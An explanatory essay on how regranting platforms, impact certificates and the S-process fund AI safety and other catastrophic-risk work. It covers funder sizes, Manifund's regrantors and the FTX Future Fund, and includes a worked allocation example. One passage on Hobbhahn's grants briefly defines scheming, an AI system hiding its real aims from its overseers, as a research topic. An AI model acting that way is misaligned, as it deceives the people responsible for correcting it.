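# How regranting and impact-certificate platforms fund work on global catastrophic risks

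## Who funds work on catastrophic risks, and why some donors delegate

Regranting and impact certificates are ways to fund charitable projects that someone other than the donor picks. In regranting, a donor gives a budget to a chosen person, the regrantor, who makes grants at their own discretion, subject only to a light review. An impact certificate is a share in a project's future prize money. Investors buy the share, the project spends their payment, and a later funder may reward the work once its results are visible. A related arrangement, the S-process, computes one set of grants from the stated preferences of several evaluators.

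All of these developed in and around effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Its donors also support malaria prevention and animal welfare, but the platforms described here mostly serve people who work on global catastrophic risks. These are risks of serious harm to humanity worldwide, such as an engineered pandemic, nuclear war or loss of control over AI. Most of the funding described below is for AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing such harm.

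The money usually passes through an intermediary. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna keep much of their charitable money in a foundation, Good Ventures. A separate organisation, Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025), chooses which research labs and policy groups receive grants. Some recipients then make grants themselves. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot now makes grants as small as $100, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running survey of who pays for AI safety.

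Two legal arrangements are common in this funding: fiscal sponsorship and donor-advised funds. Many applicants are individuals or new groups without charitable status, which makes it awkward for a donor to pay them directly. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and administers the money on their behalf. Funds use sponsors too. In 2023, a donation to the Long-Term Future Fund was legally a donation to its sponsor, Effective Ventures (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor pays in cash or shares, usually takes the tax deduction at once, and later recommends gifts from the account. Donors can therefore give up the money years before it reaches a project.

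### Four ways to decide

Coefficient Giving relies on professional staff. Of its 119 employees who work on grants, 43 sit on AI teams, and they find most grants through their own research. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post from inside Coefficient, describes how investigators routinely reshape incoming proposals, renew grants to past grantees with an eye to expanding the best of them, and look for gaps that a new organisation could fill. Longview Philanthropy has a similar staff but mainly advises wealthy donors. For smaller donors it ran the Emerging Challenges Fund, which in 2025 took $1.5 million from 2,171 people and made six grants. Longview told donors that one advantage of the fund was not having to work out for themselves how likely a project was to find money elsewhere. A grant's counterfactual impact, the difference it made compared with what would have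 happened without it, depends on that likelihood. If another funder would have paid anyway, the grant mostly freed up that funder's money.

A committee fund takes applications from anyone, and a small group of managers judges them. The Long-Term Future Fund was the main example in this field. Between January 2022 and April 2023 it paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, averaging about $37,000, and accepted 37 percent of applications (half, excluding those it rejected at a glance). In practice, a single manager often did most of the evaluation. One decision that would be hard to reach with a scoring rubric was a $220,000 grant to the researcher Alexander Turner. Oliver Habryka explained that he disagreed quite strongly with Turner's research direction but counted the grants to Turner among the fund's best of recent years, because Turner kept getting more out of that direction than Habryka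 had expected.

Donors can go further by delegating to individuals instead of a committee. At Manifund, a platform that Austin Chen founded in 2023, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, each deciding alone. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also relies on part-time evaluators, twelve in 2026, but in its main rounds an algorithm combines their recommendations, so no evaluator commits money alone.

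The remaining option is to pay after the results are in. By the end of September 2026, the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction from their users, had paid $75,000 in prizes for existing research and $132,000 in ordinary advance grants. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who has financed SFF from the start, has offered at least $5 million towards a prize for AI companies that begin inspecting one another's security. Such donors, called retroactive funders, have to guess far less about whether a project will work. Whoever covers the project's costs in the meantime takes on that risk instead, and impact certificates are an attempt to find investors for that role.

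Nearly all of these funders expect most of their grants to fail. EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, warns its donors that most early-stage grants return little or nothing and that an occasional large success makes up for the rest. This approach, called hits-based giving, makes it hard to judge any funder from a handful of grants, good or bad. It is also part of the case for letting one convinced person fund a project that a committee would have rejected.

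### How large each funder is

The figures below come from the 1 November 2026 edition of Manifund's bulletin. Manifund is itself one of the funders in the table. "Staff" means full-time equivalents who work on AI safety.

| Funder | Who decides | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Staff | $409M | 232 | $1B | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Staff | $0 | 0 | $250M | 3 |
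| Longview Philanthropy | Staff, advising donors | $60M | – | $200M | 18 |
| Macroscopic | Staff | $30M | – | $100M | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | Staff | – | – | $100M | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Evaluators and an algorithm | $35M | 88 | $64M | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | Evaluators and an algorithm | $0 | 0 | $45M | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | One manager | about $15M | – | $40M | 1 |
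| Schmidt Sciences | Staff | $10M | 27 | $20M | 2 |
| BlueDot Impact | Staff | under $0.01M | 17 | $11M | 1 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Staff | – | – | about $10M | 2 |
| Manifund | Regrantors and individual donors | $6M | 144 | $8M | 2 |
| Transformative AI Fund (until August 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund) | Committee, now staff | $1.2M | 20 | $4M | 1 |

The 2025 figures for SFF, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund come from grant records. Most of the 2026 figures are guesses of varying quality. Coefficient's billion covers all catastrophic risks, so the AI part must be smaller. Its $409 million for 2025 counts only grants in its public database, which is known to be incomplete. Longview's $200 million comes from a recruitment page that Longview has since taken down. For the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, Manifund extrapolated from about $130 million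 in grants that the Foundation was finalising in June. By November the Foundation had still not published a list of those grants. The estimate for the Tactical Opportunities Fund is based on private communications, and those for BlueDot and Manifund scale ten months of giving up to a full year.

The rows also overlap, so some money can be counted twice. Coefficient's grant to BlueDot can be counted again when BlueDot passes money on, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. The last of the Long-Term Future Fund's money appears both in its own row and in the row for Lightcone Commons, a new platform that Habryka announced in July 2026 and that runs on a version of the S-process. Manifund thinks the double counting does not change the broad picture, which seems right because so much of the total comes from Coefficient.

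If SFF, Lightcone Commons and Manifund are counted as the delegating platforms, they moved about $41 million of roughly $566 million in 2025, or 7 percent. In 2026 they are expected to move $117 million of an expected total of about $1.85 billion, or 6 percent. Adding the Tactical Opportunities Fund, where one person decides on behalf of many donors, raises the shares to about 10 percent in 2025 and 8.5 percent in 2026. Regranting in the narrow sense, meaning the $2 million from Manifund's 13 regrantors, was about a third of one percent of the 2025 total. In July 2026 Coefficient made a single grant of $160 million to the AI safety organisation Resolution, more than the three platforms together are expected to move that year.

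Delegating platforms look much larger when measured by number of grants instead of dollars. SFF made 88 grants and Manifund funded 144 projects, for a total of 232, the same as Coefficient's number of grants. Coefficient's grants averaged about $1.8 million, SFF's $390,000 and Manifund's $41,000. Several funders publish no counts, so the delegating platforms' share of all grants can't be calculated, but a person looking for a first grant is far more likely to encounter one of these platforms than the dollar figures suggest.

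The growth in delegated money comes from only a few donors. In SFF's main round of 2026, Tallinn gave $34.1 million, about what the fund had recommended in all of 2025. Moskovitz, who also funds the field's largest professional staff, joined as SFF's second funder and gave the other $29 million, nearly doubling the field's largest delegated round.

### Why delegation drew interest in 2026

Much of the interest comes from expected donations by Anthropic's founders and employees. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in the autumn at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, a promise worth $112 billion according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. In March, when the company was worth $380 billion, the same promise was worth $37.8 billion, as calculated in Transformer's *Anthropic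 employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Employees have also pledged shares, which the company matches three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites a TechCrunch estimate of $23 billion in staff pledges and $53 billion in matching shares. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their holdings until spring 2027, and part of the stock will probably go into donor-advised funds first.

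No one knows how much of this will turn into grants each year. The commonly cited estimate of about $37 billion a year comes from an essay that Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe published in May. According to The Next Web, it assumes that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees have combined assets of $370 billion and will give away 10 percent a year. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* objects that the rich gave away about 1 to 1.5 percent a year in earlier waves of new wealth, but thinks the estimate could equally be far too low. At those lower rates, $370 billion would yield between $3.7 and $5.6 billion a year for all causes. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, it would still be about as much as Coefficient gave in 2025.

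Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* names Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation as the likely main vehicles for this giving, but it is unclear whether either can hire fast enough. According to the post from inside Coefficient, hiring rounds routinely close with fewer people than planned, and having one fewer grantmaker usually means millions of dollars sit in an account for another year. The post is a recruiting pitch, so it deserves some skepticism, but Coefficient should know its own vacancies.

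Manifund cites the same shortage when it asks donors for regranting money. Its main argument is that many people's first $100,000 of grants will achieve more than a professional's last $100,000, because the newcomer starts with the best few opportunities in a circle the professional never sees. It adds that giving a promising person a budget, and a larger one if the grants look good, is easier than hiring and managing that person. The argument is plausible, but Manifund has a financial interest in it because it asks donors for 5 percent towards its own costs. The argument also depends on the newcomer stopping, or slowing down, once the obvious opportunities are gone. Manifund says many of its best regrantors have been employees of AI companies who had good judgement but no spare cash. Now that these employees are getting more money, Manifund wants them to finance part of their own regranting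 budgets.

Transformer reports a worry that donors from the AI industry will favour charities whose work suits the industry. Delegating to a regrantor would not resolve this, because a regrantor who works at Anthropic has the same loyalties as a donor who works there.

Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund until it closed, doubts that evaluation time is the main constraint. He argued in the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the field lacks the ability to notice important things that others underrate and to act on them, and that full-time grantmaking is poor training for this because it keeps people away from the work itself. His diagnosis differs from Coefficient's, but it also supports delegation, perhaps more strongly. If judgement is scarce and comes from doing research or running organisations, then people who spend most of their week doing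 those things should decide where the money goes.

Small applicants also put pressure on donors to delegate. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed at Manifund, had $1 million to give, received 581 applications and funded 33. EA Funds says that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot happens, and that many institutional funders do not make grants of that size. Coefficient has been moving toward larger grants. On 4 September 2026 it handed its grants for people changing careers to BlueDot, and five days later it opened Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new AI safety organisations with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million. By November, BlueDot had made 1,181 "rapid grants" averaging about $3,000. The German investor Jan Beckers entered the field on 14 September, committing €50 million over three to seven years and launching the GTR AI Safety Fund, which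 takes applications at any time from individuals and young organisations.

### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

For most of the past decade, the Long-Term Future Fund was the obvious place to apply for a small grant. It opened in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, when few others made grants in AI safety, and gave just under $35 million in more than 820 grants. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 in early 2023, while the fund's income fell. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, collapsed in November 2022, and the fund raised its bar to a level that would have excluded 28 percent of its earlier 2022 grants. About 45 percent of its 2022 funding had come from Open Philanthropy. Bergal and colleagues reported that in July 2023 the fund had less than $1 million in reserve and had been spending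 about that much every month.

In 2025 the fund made only 20 grants, worth $1.2 million. Its managers closed it in August 2026. Parikh explained that other funders now support much of the same work and that the managers had projects they thought more valuable (Habryka's was Lightcone Commons). A further reason was that the unusual grants he liked best, to individuals, companies or work close to policy, created legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses the fund. He had begun to choose which grants to consider based on what the Centre could comfortably handle.

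Of the roughly $3.7 million left, about $2.8 million is going to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million is seed money for a successor at EA Funds, the Transformative AI Fund. The fund has one full-time grantmaker, Lowe Lundin, and takes applications at any time for grants that will typically be under $150,000. By 1 November, none of its grants were public. Lightcone Commons had not published its results either, but Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company, said that day that the platform's funders had decided to give it $275,000.

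Parikh did not want the new team to inherit the old name, because he thought the fund's track record mostly reflected particular people's judgement. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, drew the same conclusion. Its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* does not apply its evaluation of the old fund to the new one. Longview is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, so small donors who wanted experts to spread their gifts across catastrophic risks have lost two of the established ways to do it within a few months.

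## How a regrantor turns a budget into grants

In February 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a new fund set up by the FTX Foundation, invited 21 people to give away some of its money. Each would get a budget, typically between $250,000 and a few million dollars, and about six months to spend it. The FTX Future Fund (2022) described the role as extremely independent. Regrantors had to come up with their own ideas, deal with recipients themselves and take responsibility for the quality of their grants. Staff planned to do little beyond checking each recommendation and arranging the payment.

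Several rules steered regrantors towards recipients whom other donors had missed. Staff said they were less likely to approve money for organisations that effective altruist funders already supported. They preferred regrantors without easy access to funds, and expected that many of the people they most admired would get no budget. Any budget a regrantor hadn't spent after six months expired.

The FTX Future Fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants. Part of the payment depended on whether the fund later supported a project that the regrantor had seeded (FTX Future Fund, June 2022). This rewards finding good projects early, but it also rewards guessing what the fund's staff will like, and a regrantor who gets good at that adds less independent judgement.

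In April the fund expanded to more than 100 regrantors, with budgets starting at $100,000, and set aside more than $100 million in total for them. It also recruited more than 50 "grant recommenders", who had no budget but whose suggestions staff treated with some deference. The fund assigned people to the two roles partly at random. Few funders do this, and it might eventually have let the fund test whether people find better grants when they hold a budget than when they can only make suggestions.

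### What the Future Fund reported in June 2022

By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, through regrantors, an open call for applications and its own staff.

| Route | Grants | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | about $31M | $185,000 |
| Open call | 69 | about $27M | $390,000 |
| Staff-led | 25 | about $73M | $2.9M |

The average size of a regrant is misleading because a few large grants made up most of the money. Of the 168 regrants, 110 were under $50,000 and totaled only about $2 million, while eleven of $500,000 or more totaled $23 million, about three quarters of the money. One of the eleven was a $5 million grant to Ought, which was building a research assistant on top of a language model.

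The fund's staff were most enthusiastic about regranting. They thought they would not otherwise have known about most of the regrants, and that these seemed about as good as the projects the fund supported in other ways. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to pay him to work on biosecurity policy full time. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for him to turn down a law firm.

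The open call disappointed the fund's staff. More than 1,700 applications arrived in three weeks, and the fund accepted 4 percent. Most were easy to reject, but staff spent much of their time arguing over borderline cases, and they estimated that their other activities produced more than twice as much value per hour. They had hoped to attract technology founders from outside effective altruism, but few applied. A commenter pointed out that three weeks is very little time for someone with a full-time job and no connection to the movement to develop a proposal, so the call was a weak test of that hope. The staff-led grants were good, about as expected, but the best projects would mostly have found funding anyway, and staff did not think they could make many more grants like them.

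Regranting took the FTX Future Fund's team less than half as much time per dollar as its open call, not counting the regrantors' own hours. The fund also estimated that about 80 percent of regranted dollars went to grants it would probably have been happy to make without deferring much to the regrantor. Staff presented this as a sign that they weren't wasting much. It also suggests that the regrantors' discretion changed the decision for only about a fifth of the money, and that their main contribution was finding the projects.

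Four months after the pilot began, and two months after most regrantors had joined, more than half of them had made no grants. A few very active regrantors had spent their entire budgets and received more money.

The fund planned to review grant quality more systematically in October. It shut down in November, when FTX collapsed, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund*. The June figures are therefore an early self-assessment by people who liked the programme and had seen almost no results. Manifund later wrote that the programme had distributed about $100 million. In June, that amount had been set aside but only $31 million had been granted. It isn't clear how much more was granted before the collapse.

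### One grant from start to finish

Manifund's founders had experienced regranting as recipients. An offer from a Future Fund regrantor started the first investment round of Manifold Markets, co-founder Austin Chen's prediction-market company. In May 2023, an anonymous donor who had liked the Future Fund's programme offered about $1.5 million for a similar one, and Manifund ran it on the website it had just built for impact certificates.

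The donor chose five well-known people and gave them up to about $400,000 each. According to its review of the year, Manifund thought five were too few, so it added eleven regrantors with about $50,000 each, mostly from a general grant it had received from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. One of the eleven, Gavriel Kleinwaks of the health advocacy group 1Day Sooner, was the only regrantor focused on biosecurity.

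Kleinwaks's largest grant began with a referral from Joel Becker, another regrantor. Becker knew of a three-month project on two defences against pandemics: sequencing all the genetic material in a sample to detect pathogens, and far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs. He had a conflict of interest with the recipient, so he recommended the project to Kleinwaks instead of funding it himself. She spoke to Miti Saksena and a colleague, who were behind the project and wanted to submit a proposal to the British government by October.

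Kleinwaks then gave her reasons on the project's public page. She thought a fairly small sum had a good chance of winning government support, and said such cheap wins are rare in biosecurity. She also noted that the deadline was close and her budget could cover the whole cost, about $41,700.

Manifund's staff check that each such recommendation is legitimate, legal and consistent with the charity's mission, but they don't repeat the regrantor's assessment of its merits. The donor can't veto it. Manifund's *Ways to give* explains that a veto would take up everyone's time without improving the grants much. Once staff approve the recommendation, the money goes to the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws it. At launch, Manifund expected most grants to take less than two weeks after a first conversation. By 2025, it said it could get money in the bank less than a week after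 a recommendation when necessary.

The grant left Kleinwaks with roughly $8,000. A regrantor in this position can stop or hope for a larger budget. Manifund raised the budget of Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, after he made nine grants in technical AI safety. Manifund argued in its *OpenPhil Grant Application*, a 2023 request to the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, that larger budgets for strong regrantors give them an incentive and quantify their track record. Within a single year, though, staff can mostly see how active a regrantor is and how sensible the grants look, because it takes much longer to find out whether the grants worked.

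Other regrantors did little or withdrew. Until the last weeks of 2023, much of the money given to the five well-known regrantors seemed likely to go unspent. Then Hubinger, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Gleave recommended grants in a rush, and together the regrantors offered more money than Manifund had. Manifund turned down two recommendations that it would have approved at any other time. It admitted that the best opportunities were unlikely to have all appeared in December. Deadlines had pushed people to spend the money and probably also encouraged them to wait.

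Anyone can also seek funding by posting a proposal on Manifund, where regrantors and the public can question the applicant and contribute. In 2023 people posted 150 proposals, and about 40 individual donors gave $95,000 to them. Chen spent half of his regranting budget on these projects, but regrantors generally preferred projects they had initiated.

Manifund publishes nearly everything. This is its biggest departure from the Future Fund, which kept its regrantors' names secret. Commenters on the June update worried that applicants would flood named regrantors with requests, flatter them or tailor proposals to their blog posts. Manifund accepted that risk so that outsiders could check decisions and regrantors could build a public record. Applicants whose work is too sensitive for a public page have to find another funder.

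### Budgets, totals and fees since 2023

Manifund has run the programme every year since 2023. The budgets it has described are as follows.

| Year | Regrantors | Starting budget | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, chosen by the donor | 5 | up to about $400,000 | $1.4M |
| 2023, chosen by Manifund | 11 | about $50,000 | $400,000 |
| 2025 | 10 at first announcement | $100,000 or more | $2.25M raised by then |
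| 2026, smaller plan | 10–15 | $100,000, plus top-ups | $2M |
| 2026, larger plan | 15 proven, 20 others | $200,000 and $50,000 | $5M |

The first ten regrantors for 2025 included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, and Becker, by then at the AI evaluation group METR. Manifund (2025) ideally wanted regrantors to spend at least five hours a month on the role. It encouraged small, fast grants to people whom large funders had not noticed, and was less excited about organisations that had already raised $1 million.

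By July 2026, regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects, according to Manifund's dashboard *Where regrantors give*, which lists 22 regrantors. It also lists all 146 grants in the 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026 and used $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget. About half of those grants were for $5,000 or less. Adding up the grants by person shows that Nanda and Becker gave about 40 percent of the money, while Chen and Ryan Kidd, who runs the research training programme MATS, made 68 of the 146 grants. Three of the ten people first announced as regrantors for 2025 do not appear in the list.

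Manifund has since put the total at $5.64 million, less than a third of the $18 million that has reached projects through the site.

On a $2 million round, Manifund's 5 percent fee comes to $100,000. Manifund prefers charging the fee to raising money separately for its operations, because if donors won't pay it, the service probably isn't worth what it costs. This reasoning is sound, but the fee has not been Manifund's only support. In 2023, Manifund could also use the general grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

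### Regrantors with their own money

In 2026 Manifund began inviting people with at least $50,000 to give away to become self-funded regrantors. These donors choose the grants themselves instead of delegating the decision. Manifund mainly handles the administration, acting as fiscal sponsor, getting the agreements signed and transferring the money. It also gives donors a supply of proposals and other regrantors to discuss them with. Manifund argues that many of the best grants pay for things like a researcher's travel or a few months between jobs, which most donor-advised funds can't support directly because they only give to registered charities.

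Regrantors can also lend or invest. Jueyan Zhang, who manages the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, has used Manifund to invest in the companies Equistamp ($400,000) and Seldon ($350,000), and to lend $400,000 to the research lab Ink & Switch. Loan repayments and investment proceeds generally return to the regrantor's account for further use. Manifund recommends loans or investments for companies, especially for amounts of $100,000 or more, because it thinks people spend money more carefully when they have to repay it or give up shares for it.

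Manifund had tried both investments and loans in 2023. Chen and another regrantor put $40,000 into Lantern Bioworks, which was developing a bacterium to prevent tooth decay, under a contract that would later turn the money into shares. Manifund itself made two loans of $300,000, one to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, and the other to the trading firm of Marcus Abramovitch, a Manifund regrantor. Manifund says it made a good return on both loans.

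A newer option is a purchase agreement, in which the donor promises to pay for a specified result. In one, the donor offered $10,000 for three long essays from The New Critic.

### Does the argument for regranting hold up?

Speed is the easiest advantage of regranting to defend. One person can approve a grant without waiting for a committee to meet, and both the law student's grant and Kleinwaks's depended on that. But the turnaround times Manifund advertises mostly start once a regrantor is interested, so they leave out the months when a busy regrantor isn't looking and the wait of an applicant no regrantor has noticed. Regranting may therefore be fast only for people a regrantor already wants to fund. In 2023, Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* acknowledged that it was less happy with its feedback and response times to applicants.

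The evidence that regrantors benefit from local knowledge is better than one might expect from such small programmes. The Future Fund found that most of its regrants were new to its staff, and Hubinger granted $100,000 to the founders of Timaeus, one of whom he had mentored. But this closeness also makes mistakes harder to spot, because a mentor who knows a young researcher better than a professional grantmaker could is also more likely to overrate them.

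Manifund claims that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional's last $100,000. For this to be true, the newcomer must know of projects that are better than the weakest ones the professional funds, and that the professional is unlikely to fund anyway. The newcomer must also recognise which of their friends' and colleagues' projects are good, and stop making grants when those run out.

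The Future Fund's judgement is encouraging on the first two points. If regrants were on average about as good as the fund's other grants, they were better than the weakest of those grants, and the argument requires only that. But staff made that judgement before the projects had done much.

Manifund's 2025 cycle fits the argument less well. Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for superintelligent AI, received the most, with $365,000 from five regrantors. Lightcone received $135,000 from four. Alexandra Bates spent her entire recorded $100,000 on these two, and Ethan Perez of Anthropic gave $100,000 of his $110,000 to Forethought. These may well have been excellent grants, but they don't look like discoveries made through a regrantor's personal contacts. Two regrantors, Lauren Mangla and Thomas Larsen, defended their grants to Lightcone by saying it struggles to get money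 from the usual funders. That is a good reason to want independent donors, but it doesn't depend on the regrantor knowing something that professionals don't.

Becker's $150,000 grant to Lyptus Research, a new AI safety group in Sydney, is closer to what Manifund describes, although he wrote that he relied very heavily on his colleagues' opinion of its founder.

Regrantors also seem to find it difficult to stop making grants. In December 2025 Hobbhahn gave Lightcone $25,000, about half of what he had left, and explained that this wasn't what he had meant to fund. He had wanted to support individuals studying scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. His grants for the whole cycle totaled only about $83,000, so he apparently ran out of the projects he had in mind before he had spent his first $100,000.

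If Anthropic's money arrives, the most important argument for regranting is that it scales, since handing out more budgets is easier than hiring more staff. Getting people to use the budgets is harder than handing them out, as the idle regrantors at the Future Fund showed.

Regranting may not save much labour either. If Manifund's 13 regrantors each spent the recommended five hours a month, they gave away their $2 million in 2025 at about $2,600 an hour. Coefficient's 75 AI safety staff, each working 2,000 hours a year, would have granted its $409 million at about $2,700 an hour. Both estimates are very rough, and the first leaves out Manifund's own two staff. But Coefficient's average grant was well over a hundred times larger than the $14,000 average in the 2025 regranting cycle. Small grants usually take far more work per dollar, so matching Coefficient's hourly rate would be impressive.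 Regrantors' hours also come from people who would never take a job as a grantmaker.

Working part-time can limit how much regrantors do, though, and in 2023 this was clearest among the five with the largest budgets. Manifund found that they made fewer grants than the smaller regrantors and took less part in discussions. Its explanation was that such people are in high demand, and that even a $400,000 budget was too little to justify much of their time. The five initiated five grants with a combined budget of $1.4 million, while the eleven smaller regrantors initiated eleven with a combined $400,000.

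### Who gets a budget

These results are also evidence against choosing regrantors by reputation. The anonymous donor had picked people with excellent credentials, while Manifund had deliberately included some with little or no record as grantmakers, and Manifund rated its own group slightly higher (8 out of 10 against 7). Manifund was scoring its own choices, but the two groups did differ in activity. That year Chen also sought money to give budgets to five to 20 "offbeat" people who might have no connection to effective altruism.

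The pool of regrantors has not widened much since then. For 2026, Manifund published a list of 34 people it would like as regrantors, not all of whom had agreed. Fifteen had been Manifund regrantors before, and another four had received early funding from it. Manifund listed one person under the heading for people with interesting networks, a college student on leave to work at Constellation, an AI safety centre, and said it could use more people of that kind.

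Choosing former regrantors makes sense if they have proved themselves. Manifund compares them to angel investors, who have more to invest after backing successful companies. But an investor's wealth depends on what those companies end up being worth, while a regrantor's budget depends on what Manifund and its donors think of the grants. Manifund also says it is happy with all its past regrantors, apart from one possible exception that looks like a joke. A good record doesn't help donors much in choosing between regrantors if almost all of them have one.

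Within days of the launch, an anonymous commenter made the first complaint about favouritism, objecting that Rachel Weinberg, Manifund's engineer and Chen's wife, had a $50,000 budget despite little experience. Chen replied that he and Weinberg needed budgets to test their own product properly, and invited critics to judge Weinberg's grants. Her grants may well have been good (she was an early supporter of Timaeus), but most people with equally good judgement never had the chance to show it.

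### Regrantors who follow one another

Manifund tells donors that regrantors form closer relationships with recipients than professional grantmakers can, because a professional may be responsible for hundreds of grants. But in its review of 2023, Manifund found that regrantors often explained publicly why they were giving but, as far as it could tell, had little contact with recipients afterward. Manifund offered no further support itself, though it considered asking regrantors to check in monthly. It praises one exception, Becker, for following up with recipients. Without such contact, a regrantor misses the easiest way to find out whether a grant was a mistake, as do other regrantors who relied on the same public endorsement.

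Regrantors often rely on one another's assessments. After Hubinger supported Timaeus in 2023, Weinberg and Kidd added money because he had endorsed it, and Manifund presents this kind of reliance as one of the benefits of joining. It is a sensible way for someone with five hours a month to save time. But three regrantors who rely on the same assessment don't provide the many independent assessments that are part of the case for regranting.

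A count of the grants listed by Manifund shows that 25 of the 88 projects in the 2025 cycle received money from two or more regrantors. Those 25 received about $1.3 million, close to two thirds of the total. Not all of this was imitation. Sometimes the second contribution was tiny, as when Gavin Leech gave $97,000 to a feature film about people gradually losing control to AI and Chen gave $3,000. Other projects may have cost more than one regrantor could afford, or have impressed several regrantors separately. Manifund lists only the month of each grant, which isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

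Regrantors sometimes wait for one another to fund a project. If two of them like it, each would rather the other paid, since that leaves more in their own budget for something else. Manifund noticed this in its first months and called it "funding chicken". Many regrantors wanted Apollo Research to be funded, but Manifund had to coordinate between three of them to make the $310,000 grant, its largest at the time.

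## How the S-process combines evaluators' preferences

The S-process uses software to divide a project's cost between everyone who wants to fund it, so nobody has to wait for someone else to pay first. SFF has used the process since 2019, mostly to give away Tallinn's money. The S stands for "simulation" because evaluators and donors enter their preferences, see which grants would result, and can change their preferences until the round closes.

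### From curves to grants

Each evaluator draws a marginal value function for every application they consider worth funding. The curve shows how much good the next dollar would do, given how much money the project already has, and it falls as funding increases. For example, a group's first $50,000 might keep its only researcher employed, while its tenth $50,000 might pay for something it could do without.

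The donor draws the same kind of curve for each evaluator. A high starting point means the donor trusts the evaluator's best ideas, and a slow decline means the donor thinks the evaluator has plenty of good ones.

The evaluators then meet to compare their assessments. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), they pick topics by approval voting, in which everyone marks as many topics as they like and the most popular are discussed first. They revise their curves as they talk, and the software recalculates the grants. Their numbers become final when the last meeting ends. The donor adjusts the curves for evaluators along the way and can still change individual grants at the end.

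The calculation needs only two functions. Let vₑₚ(x) be the value evaluator e places on the next dollar to project p when p has received x dollars from all the evaluators together. Let wₑ(b) be the value the donor places on the next dollar entrusted to evaluator e when e already has b dollars to allocate.

The software first divides the donor's money among the evaluators, sending each dollar to the evaluator with the highest wₑ(b). Then the evaluators take turns. On evaluator e's turn, the software gives a small part of e's budget to the project with the highest vₑₚ(x), and x for that project rises by the same amount. This continues until the budgets run out or no evaluator sees any value in giving more.

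### An example with two evaluators

Suppose a donor has $120,000 and two evaluators, Asha and Ben. The donor's curve for Asha starts at 10 and falls by one point for every $10,000. The curve for Ben starts at 7 and falls by one point for every $20,000. Asha gets the first $30,000, which brings her curve down to 7, the same as Ben's. After that, the two curves fall together, and the money runs out when Asha and Ben have $60,000 each and both curves have reached 4.

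They have three applications to consider. To keep the arithmetic simple, all their curves fall by one point for every $10,000 a project receives and stop at zero. The curves start at these values:

| | Policy group | Theory project | Training course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Ben | 9 | 0 | 6 |

If each turn moves $20,000, the round takes six turns.

| Turn | Evaluator's two best options | Money goes to | Totals so far (policy, theory, course) |
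|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Asha | Policy 10, theory 7 | Policy | $20,000, $0, $0 |
| 2, Ben | Policy 7, course 6 | Policy | $40,000, $0, $0 |
| 3, Asha | Theory 7, policy 6 | Theory | $40,000, $20,000, $0 |
| 4, Ben | Course 6, policy 5 | Course | $40,000, $20,000, $20,000 |
| 5, Asha | Policy 6, theory 5 | Policy | $60,000, $20,000, $20,000 |
| 6, Ben | Course 4, policy 3 | Course | $60,000, $20,000, $40,000 |

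Ben's value for the policy group has fallen to 7 by his first turn because Asha has just given it $20,000. The size of the turns slightly affects the allocation. If Asha and Ben gave one dollar at a time, the policy group would still get $60,000, but half would come from each of them, and the other two projects would get $30,000 each.

The donor can use the same curves to see what would happen under a different arrangement. If Asha controlled the whole $120,000, the policy group would get $80,000, the theory project $40,000 and the course nothing. Multiplying all of Asha's numbers by a hundred would change nothing, because the software compares them only with one another, and her influence depends on the donor's curve for her.

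The S-process can count grants from other funders as money an applicant already has. In the second half of 2023, Tallinn was also the largest donor to another programme, Lightspeed Grants, which had many of the same applicants. Lightspeed decided first, and SFF entered its grant amounts into the S-process to avoid giving the same people too much.

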